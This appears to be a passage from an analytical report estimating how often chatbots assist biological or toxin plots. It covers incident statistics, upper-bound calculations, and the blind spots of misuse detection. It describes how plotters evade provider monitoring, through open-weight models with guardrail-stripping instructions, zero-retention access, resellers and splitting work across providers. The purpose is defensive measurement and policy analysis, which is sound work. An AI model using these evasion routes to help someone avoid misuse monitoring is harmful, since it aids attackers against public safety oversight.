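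Much of the data comes from the University of Maryland. Its terrorism research consortium, START, counted 74 incidents involving biological agents or toxins from 1990 to 2011, all with political or ideological motives. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, uses a later database from the same university and cites an older count by the researcher Seth Carus. *Ricin Threat and the Jihadist Conspiracy against India* (Roul, 2025) counts only ricin incidents.

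| Count | Period | What it includes | Number | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START | 1990–2011 | Incidents of any kind, from expressed interest to use | 74 | 3.4 |
| START, use only | 1990–2011 | Incidents in which somebody used the agent | About 19 | 0.9 |
| Maryland database, in Righetti | From 1990 to about 2024 | Attempts to obtain a biological weapon | 130 | About 4 |
| Maryland database, successes only | From 1990 to about 2024 | Attempts in which the plotters obtained one | 26 | Under 1 |
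| Carus, in Righetti | 20th century | Terrorists interested in a biological weapon | 14 | 0.1 |
| Roul | 1978–2025 | Ricin plots and incidents | Over 40 | Over 0.8 |

The first and third rows roughly agree, at around four a year, but they come from the same university and probably share many cases. Carus's count is far lower, which must partly reflect stricter criteria. Counts from a single database can also differ widely. Elsewhere in the same report, Righetti takes only 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents from that database for 1993 to 2024, apparently using a narrower filter.

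Past ricin incidents are the closest match for the two probable chatbot cases. Roul found no mass casualties in more than 40 incidents, and attributes this to plotters never getting beyond crude preparations. Alexe repeats the figure from the same source, so it isn't a second count. Ricin has killed individuals, though. Roul's list begins with the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov, whom an assassin killed with ricin in London in 1978, and it was complete before the toxin killed a mother and daughter in Italy. Markov's killing is widely attributed to state security services, so the list includes more than terrorists and criminals.

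All of these counts include only incidents that became public. Righetti notes about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, while some experts interviewed for the report felt strongly that the true rate of people intending to use ricin was above ten a year, more than 30 times higher. The experts may be wrong, and their estimate includes people who intend to use ricin but are never caught, but police have no general obligation to report the plots they stop.

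A case from Arkansas shows that detection can depend on luck. A man made ricin at home, supposedly for traps against trespassers, and made himself very ill in the process. The sheriff's office learned of it from an anonymous tip in January 2024, according to *Winslow Man Sentenced to 8 years in Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Arkansas, 2025). The announcement doesn't mention a chatbot. START's method would also exclude him because he had no evident ideological motive.

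Only about four plots a year have been recorded, so we should expect few chatbot cases. Suppose that rate still holds, half of today's plotters use a chatbot for their plots, and half of those uses become public. We would then expect one known case a year, or two over 2025 and 2026. There has been one, the Hyderabad doctor's plot, and with an average of two, the chance of seeing one or none is about 40%. Both halves are guesses, but on these assumptions the record is roughly what we would expect if chatbots had simply become another tool that plotters use.

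An increase in plots caused by chatbots would also be hard to detect. With an average of four plots a year, chance alone produces eight or more in about one year out of twenty. If the rate doubled, a typical year would bring eight plots, and an analyst looking at that year alone could barely distinguish the change from chance. Detecting the increase would probably take several years of data, and the databases are published with a delay.

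### What four years without an attack can rule out

If there really have been no biological attacks involving chatbots, we can use their absence to set an upper limit on how often they happen. Chatbots have featured in other violence. ASIS International lists the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025, a school stabbing in Finland in May 2025, and the Tumbler Ridge shooting. None of these involved a biological agent or toxin. Pearl observes that most of the sinister help consumer chatbots have allegedly given is general advice and encouragement.

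As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known biological attack in which a chatbot gave material help, though one may have happened without anyone recognising it. The Italian ricin deaths are the case most likely to change that. If the murder investigation is right, they were a toxin attack, but investigators haven't reported that the killer used a chatbot.

Assume that such attacks occur independently at a constant average rate of $r$ a year. The probability of seeing none in $T$ years is

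$$e^{-rT}$$

A 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives $r = \ln(20)/T$, which is close to $3/T$. ChatGPT came out four years ago, so the limit is about 0.75 attacks a year. The clean record is strong evidence against much higher rates. At five attacks a year, the chance of four clean years would be about two in a billion.

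Four years without a documented chatbot-assisted attack refute the prediction that chatbots would be causing a steady stream of biological attacks by now, but they don't establish much else. START's figures imply that terrorists used a biological agent a little under 0.9 times a year, with or without help. Four years with no chatbot-assisted attacks are therefore compatible with chatbots assisting in almost that many a year on average.

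The limit is also looser for today's chatbots, because those of 2022 were much weaker. If only models from GPT-5 onwards count, the period without a confirmed case is about 16 months and the limit rises to roughly 2.25 a year. For models as capable as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, the period is half a year and the limit is 6 a year. The limit over four years would also rise, from 0.75 to about 1.2 a year, if a chatbot turned out to have materially helped the Italian poisoner.

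The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Barely lethal* (2013) describes three American ricin incidents between April and June 2013, and reports that more people used the toxin in those months than in any earlier three-month period. Three incidents could be a coincidence, but Righetti argues that terrorism generally comes in waves, and cites jihadist attacks in the West, which rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. If attacks cluster, long quiet periods are common even when the average rate is high, so four quiet years are weaker evidence than the formula implies.

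### Rare events with very large harm

Most concern about biological weapons is about an epidemic, which could kill far more people than every past biological attack by terrorists combined. Suppose an attack killing 2.5 million people happens once every 500 years on average, which is equivalent to 5,000 deaths a year. Someone who kept records for 50 years would have about a 90% chance of seeing no such attack, and might reasonably but wrongly report that the average was zero.

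Righetti's report estimates this risk for attacks by individuals or very small groups. It starts with the number of people who have relevant training, then estimates what share of them could make a virus without getting caught and would want to try. It then estimates the chance that a released virus starts an epidemic and the number of people it would kill. The baseline estimate is a 0.15% chance per year of an epidemic from such an attack. In a scenario where AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to produce a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with the planning, the chance rises to 1.0% per year. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 per year, assuming no further safeguards.

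Four years without an epidemic attack is very weak evidence against the higher rate, even though that rate implies 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. The chance of seeing no attack in four years is 99.4% at the baseline rate and 96.1% at the higher one. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now put the probability of the baseline rate at about 51%.

These estimates are very uncertain. For the AI scenario, Righetti gives a 90% range from 0.15% to 13% a year, and much of that spread comes from guessing how many people would want to start an epidemic. Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model, and their median estimate for the AI scenario was somewhat lower, at 0.6%. A sceptic can fairly object that multiplying a guessed probability by millions of deaths will produce an alarming number whatever the evidence. The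 clean record can't settle this dispute, because it fits both views equally well.

Waiting for more data would take too long to settle the disagreement. By the same formula, ruling out a rate of 1% a year would take 300 years without an attack. Evidence about epidemic risk has to come from other sources, such as experiments on what novices can do with a model's help, or better counts of people at the earlier stages of an attempt, where there are enough cases to detect a change.

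## What detection cannot see

A full count of attempts would include people whom no company or police force has noticed. Some use models that nobody monitors. Others use ChatGPT or Claude in ways that give the provider too little evidence to recognize the attempt, or ask about subjects that the provider chose not to block.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. After releasing the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), a developer can't observe or trace what people do with them, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains. The developer can't recall them either, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If somebody runs such a model on a home computer and asks it about ricin, the only record is on that computer, and police will see it only if they seize the machine.

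Unmonitored use is common. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a 293-day scan of the internet for computers that run open-weight models with one popular program. The scan found 175,108 of them in 130 countries, and at least 201 had standard instructions that remove the models' safety guardrails. It didn't look for biological use, and it presumably missed most private users, because by default the program accepts connections only from its own machine.

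An attacker who uses an open-weight model instead of the best closed models may lose little capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. In August 2025, OpenAI's own open-weight model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of its leading closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models also refuse less. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models in which the strictest refused almost every dangerous question, and no open-weight model refused nearly as many.

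However, the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and expert staff, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* predicts that the risk at the frontier will come mainly from well-resourced actors. A poisoner working at home would have to use a smaller open-weight model or a service like ChatGPT, which the Ohio letter-writer used and the Hyderabad doctor reportedly used.

According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Investigators know this partly because the images circulate. A private conversation about a toxin produces nothing that circulates, so a similar shift to open-weight models for biological harm could go unnoticed for much longer.

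Most of the proposed remedies would make models less dangerous but would not make harmful users easier to detect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing for worst-case misuse before release and filtering dangerous material out of the training data. It calls filtering the safeguard that is hardest to remove afterwards. It also recommends developing tools to trace harmful models to their origin. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which has the advantage of working whichever model the customer used.

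### Conversations that the provider doesn't keep

Zero data retention mainly applies to businesses that connect their own software to a model. The provider's classifiers still check each exchange as it happens, but staff cannot reread it afterwards. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the arrangement keeps customers' content out of the company's abuse-monitoring logs. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction separately, and that some risks become visible only across several interactions, including threats disguised as routine research.

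Anthropic reports that users of the covert platform in the chikungunya case kept reaching Claude through zero-retention services after the ban in May 2026, which is direct evidence of this gap.

Anthropic's first remedy was to require 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, starting in June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on those terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes the company as backing away after this pushback, but the headline overstates the change. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave 30 days as the default, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers.

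Anthropic and OpenAI now both want to use software to look for patterns in data that the customer controls. Anthropic is phasing in a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. In OpenAI's version, automated systems compare related exchanges and report only the category and severity of a problem to OpenAI.

This could work well for a hospital with one malicious employee. It would work much less well for a customer like the chikungunya platform, because OpenAI lets customers decide whether to share the flagged text, and a business that exists to hide its users would refuse. OpenAI could still ban the platform, but might never learn what its users had been doing. Anthropic's retention rule covers only the Fable and Mythos models, but all five of the biological cases involved other models, which keep their old terms. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data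 Retention Policies* points out that neither company has published an independent audit of its new design.

### Hidden users and divided work

A provider may have a full record of a conversation and still not know who the user is. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. In papers from two 2024 computer science conferences, they found 92 projects that used commercial language models, 21 of which used at least one such reseller. They then traced those resellers to other papers, which brought the total to 17 resellers and 187 papers. Individuals who don't transparently disclose their identities run 15 of the 17 resellers.

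There is a real gap in detecting misuse by people who reach chatbots through resellers. But a company that treated all of these customers as suspects would mostly be suspecting ordinary researchers, chiefly computer scientists, many of them in countries where the official services aren't available.

The customers may not know which model they are using either. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 connections sold by three of the resellers, and 11 failed a test of whether the advertised model was answering. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, and that those customers thought they were talking to Moonshot's model, Kimi. If police learned that a plotter had used Kimi, the relevant conversation could be in Anthropic's logs, under an account the plotter didn't know about.

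Some people split their work between providers, as happened with the chikungunya platform, so that each provider sees only part of it. In a clearer example, from fraud, Anthropic describes a network of dating apps that used Claude for fake personas and other companies' models for suggested replies and pictures. Nobody could have recognised the deception from a single exchange.

Identity checks are the main remedy for hidden users. For projects split across companies' chatbots, Alexe proposes that the companies share patterns of toxin-related abuse through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. Sharing patterns protects privacy better than sharing names, but two companies won't learn from it that each is seeing half of the same person's project.

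### Ordinary science and permitted subjects

A detector can also have no reason to flag a request, even with access to the whole conversation and information about the user. This happens when the request looks like ordinary science or concerns a subject that the company decided not to block. Most of the work in Anthropic's venom and toxin cases got through for the second reason.

Those cases prove that the gap is real, but not that attackers have used it. The same is true of the published evidence on most of these gaps.

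Companies usually address this with trusted access. *ABC-Bench* suggests a version in which a developer would block the most dangerous abilities for everyone and offer others, such as operating laboratory robots, according to each user's access tier.

### Who gets caught

All these gaps favour careful people. Someone who hides their intent and runs their own model is very hard to catch, unlike someone who announces a wish to kill their parents. Anthropic makes the same argument when it says open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor.

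Detection can heavily skew the record toward careless people. Suppose 100 careless people and 100 careful people each make an attempt, and a company catches 80 of the careless ones and 4 of the careful ones. Its files would contain 84 people, 95% of them careless. Anyone who relied on those files would conclude that nearly everyone who makes an attempt is careless, when only half are.

The calculation doesn't show that there are capable attackers whom nobody has caught, because it assumed 100 careful people from the start. If there had been none, the files would have contained 80 careless people and looked almost the same. A year without widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models is still evidence of safety, however weak, because it is at least a little more likely if there are no attackers than if there are some. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that the absence of such misuse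 "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety", which is fair as a warning against complacency but slightly wrong if taken literally.

A lack of detected attempts is weak evidence against hidden attackers. It can never make them more likely, and how much less likely it makes them depends on how often they would give themselves away. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a group of capable attackers is at work, and that such a group would have a 90% chance of going unnoticed in any given year. After one year with no detections, that person should lower the 50% to about 47%, and after ten, to about 26%.

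People who believe in hidden attackers should therefore be able to name some observation that would make them less confident. Police often seize computers from violent suspects. If forensic teams routinely checked these for conversations with open-weight models and kept finding nothing about toxins or pathogens, that would count against a large hidden population. If a company reran last year's conversations through a much better detector and staff still found no plotters, its earlier detector probably hadn't missed many. Neither search would reveal a state programme that kept its work on its own machines. The best evidence of such a programme would probably come from a defector, as it did with Biopreparat.

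The scientists in Anthropic's five cases all hid something, and the company still found them. If careful poisoners were common on Claude, we might expect its investigators to have found one by now. But the scientists' false locations probably helped expose some of them, and a poisoner in Ohio would not need to fake a location. Overall, this is some evidence against large numbers of careful poisoners using the major chatbots, and almost no evidence about people who run their own models.

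### Estimating the unseen total

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and later checking what share of a second catch has marks. The same method, known as capture–recapture, could in principle estimate the number of plotters nobody has found.

Imagine that police know of 12 plots in which somebody used a certain company's chatbot, and that the company had independently flagged 3 of them. Its detection rate would be about 3 in 12, or 25%. If the company had flagged 20 genuine plots altogether, those 20 would be about a quarter of the total, so there would be about 80. In general, if one record contains $n_1$ cases, the other contains $n_2$, and $m$ cases appear in both, the estimated total is

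$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. Three out of 12 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 57% for the true detection rate, which would put the total between roughly 35 and 360. Even with that range, we would know far more about the total than anybody does now.

The method works if the plots known to police are a fair sample, even if the company mostly catches careless people. Careful plotters would then appear in the police sample in their true proportion, and the company's failure to flag them would correctly lower its measured detection rate. The method goes wrong when police and the company tend to catch the same kind of people. In the following invented example, each finds half of the careless plotters and one in 40 of the careful ones.

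| | Careless plotters | Careful plotters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Known to police | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Flagged by the company | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| In both records | 5 | 0 | 5 |

An analyst with these two records would calculate a detection rate of 42% (5 in 12) and a total of 29 plots, but the true rate is 12% and the true total is 100. The estimate was meant to account for careful plotters, but it leaves out most of them.

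Referrals can also make a company's detection look better than it is. Deputies in Florida learned about the woman who threatened a sheriff's office because Anthropic told them. If cases like hers made up much of the police record, the company would appear to have flagged nearly every plot the police knew about. Analysts could leave out the cases that began with a company's report, but they would lose a few that police would have found anyway.

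For biology, nobody can yet make even a flawed estimate of this kind, because neither police nor companies have published which cases appear in both their records. The Hyderabad doctor is the only known plotter who belongs in both, if the accusation holds. Published accounts attribute his arrest to a tip-off and don't mention an earlier flag from OpenAI. The September report gives no list or count to compare with police files. Among violent cases generally, the Tumbler Ridge shooter is a known overlap, since OpenAI had flagged and banned the account months before the attack, but one case isn't enough to estimate a rate.

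AI companies could start with plots that are already public, such as the dozen or so that the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism collected. Each company could report how many of the plotters had used its product and how many of those it had flagged before the arrest. The figures would mostly cover gun and bomb plots, and they would still overstate detection if police catch mainly careless people. But they would be measurements rather than guesses, and companies could publish them without naming anyone.

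### Who publishes, and why

Until then, outsiders depend on what companies, leakers and police choose to tell them. Anthropic chose which cases to put in its September report. It had reasons to want attention, and a report full of foiled plots makes a company look vigilant. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) points out that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that one of its researchers had announced his resignation over the industry's conduct two days before the report came out.

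The report's recommendations also suit its publisher, Anthropic. It concludes that safe access to advanced biology requires data retention, the policy that had just cost the company some business. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic had acknowledged in August that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt it if rivals didn't adopt the same one. If everybody had to retain data, that disadvantage would disappear. OpenAI has promised its business customers zero retention, so it gains if people believe that software can catch misuse without retained data.

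Neither interest makes the company's claims false. Some of what Anthropic published is embarrassing, which makes it easier to believe. The company disclosed the chikungunya operator's quick return and the lapse with its contractors, and The Next Web reports that it downgraded its own February verdict in its August Risk Report. The choice of cases and the recommendations deserve more suspicion than the facts within each case.

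Anthropic's openness about biology put its name next to "biological weapons" in headlines around the world, and companies that published nothing on the subject avoided this. Ranking companies from fewest published cases to most would therefore partly penalize honesty.

The conversations that leak tend to be the most alarming ones, and early police claims can be exaggerated, as they probably were in the Hyderabad case. Police also have reasons to withhold details, since describing how they found a plot can help the next plotter avoid detection.

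### What outsiders could check

The simplest improvement would be for each company to publish the same few figures for the same period, such as how many users its staff reviewed over biology concerns, how many of those users had stated an intent to harm someone, and how many it banned or reported to police. An outside auditor could then read a random sample of the files to check whether staff had sorted them correctly. OpenAI could include its figures in the regular safety reports it has promised.

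The numbers would be comparable only if companies defined them the same way. Companies would need to agree on whether to count people or accounts. They would also need to count toxins separately from pathogens, and bans for a false location separately from bans for a threat. Otherwise, one company could count Anthropic's five scientists as five attempts and another could count no attempts at all.

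Audited counts would still leave out the attempts that staff never reviewed. Researchers could measure part of that gap by planting requests. For example, a government body could send a company 100 scripted attempts, with its executives' agreement but without telling its reviewers, and count how many the reviewers caught. If they caught 60, the company would be expected to catch roughly 50% to 70% of users who behave like the script. The Government Accountability Office has shown that covert testing of chatbots is practical, although it studied the chatbots' answers, not the systems for detecting misuse. This method is limited because the scripts would have to imitate careful plotters, and nobody has a good sample of them.

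Privacy is a fair objection to letting researchers read real conversations. Alexe suggests that companies log signals instead of transcripts, such as a cluster of toxin-related questions in one session, and track trends using aggregated data without names. This could show whether such questions are becoming more common, which nobody outside the companies can tell now, but it wouldn't establish anyone's intent.

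None of this would cover people who run their own models. The police are the most practical source of information about them. In every poisoning or terrorism case, they could record which models they found on the suspect's devices, what the suspect asked, and what the model answered. Investigators often have this information already, but they rarely publish the models' answers.
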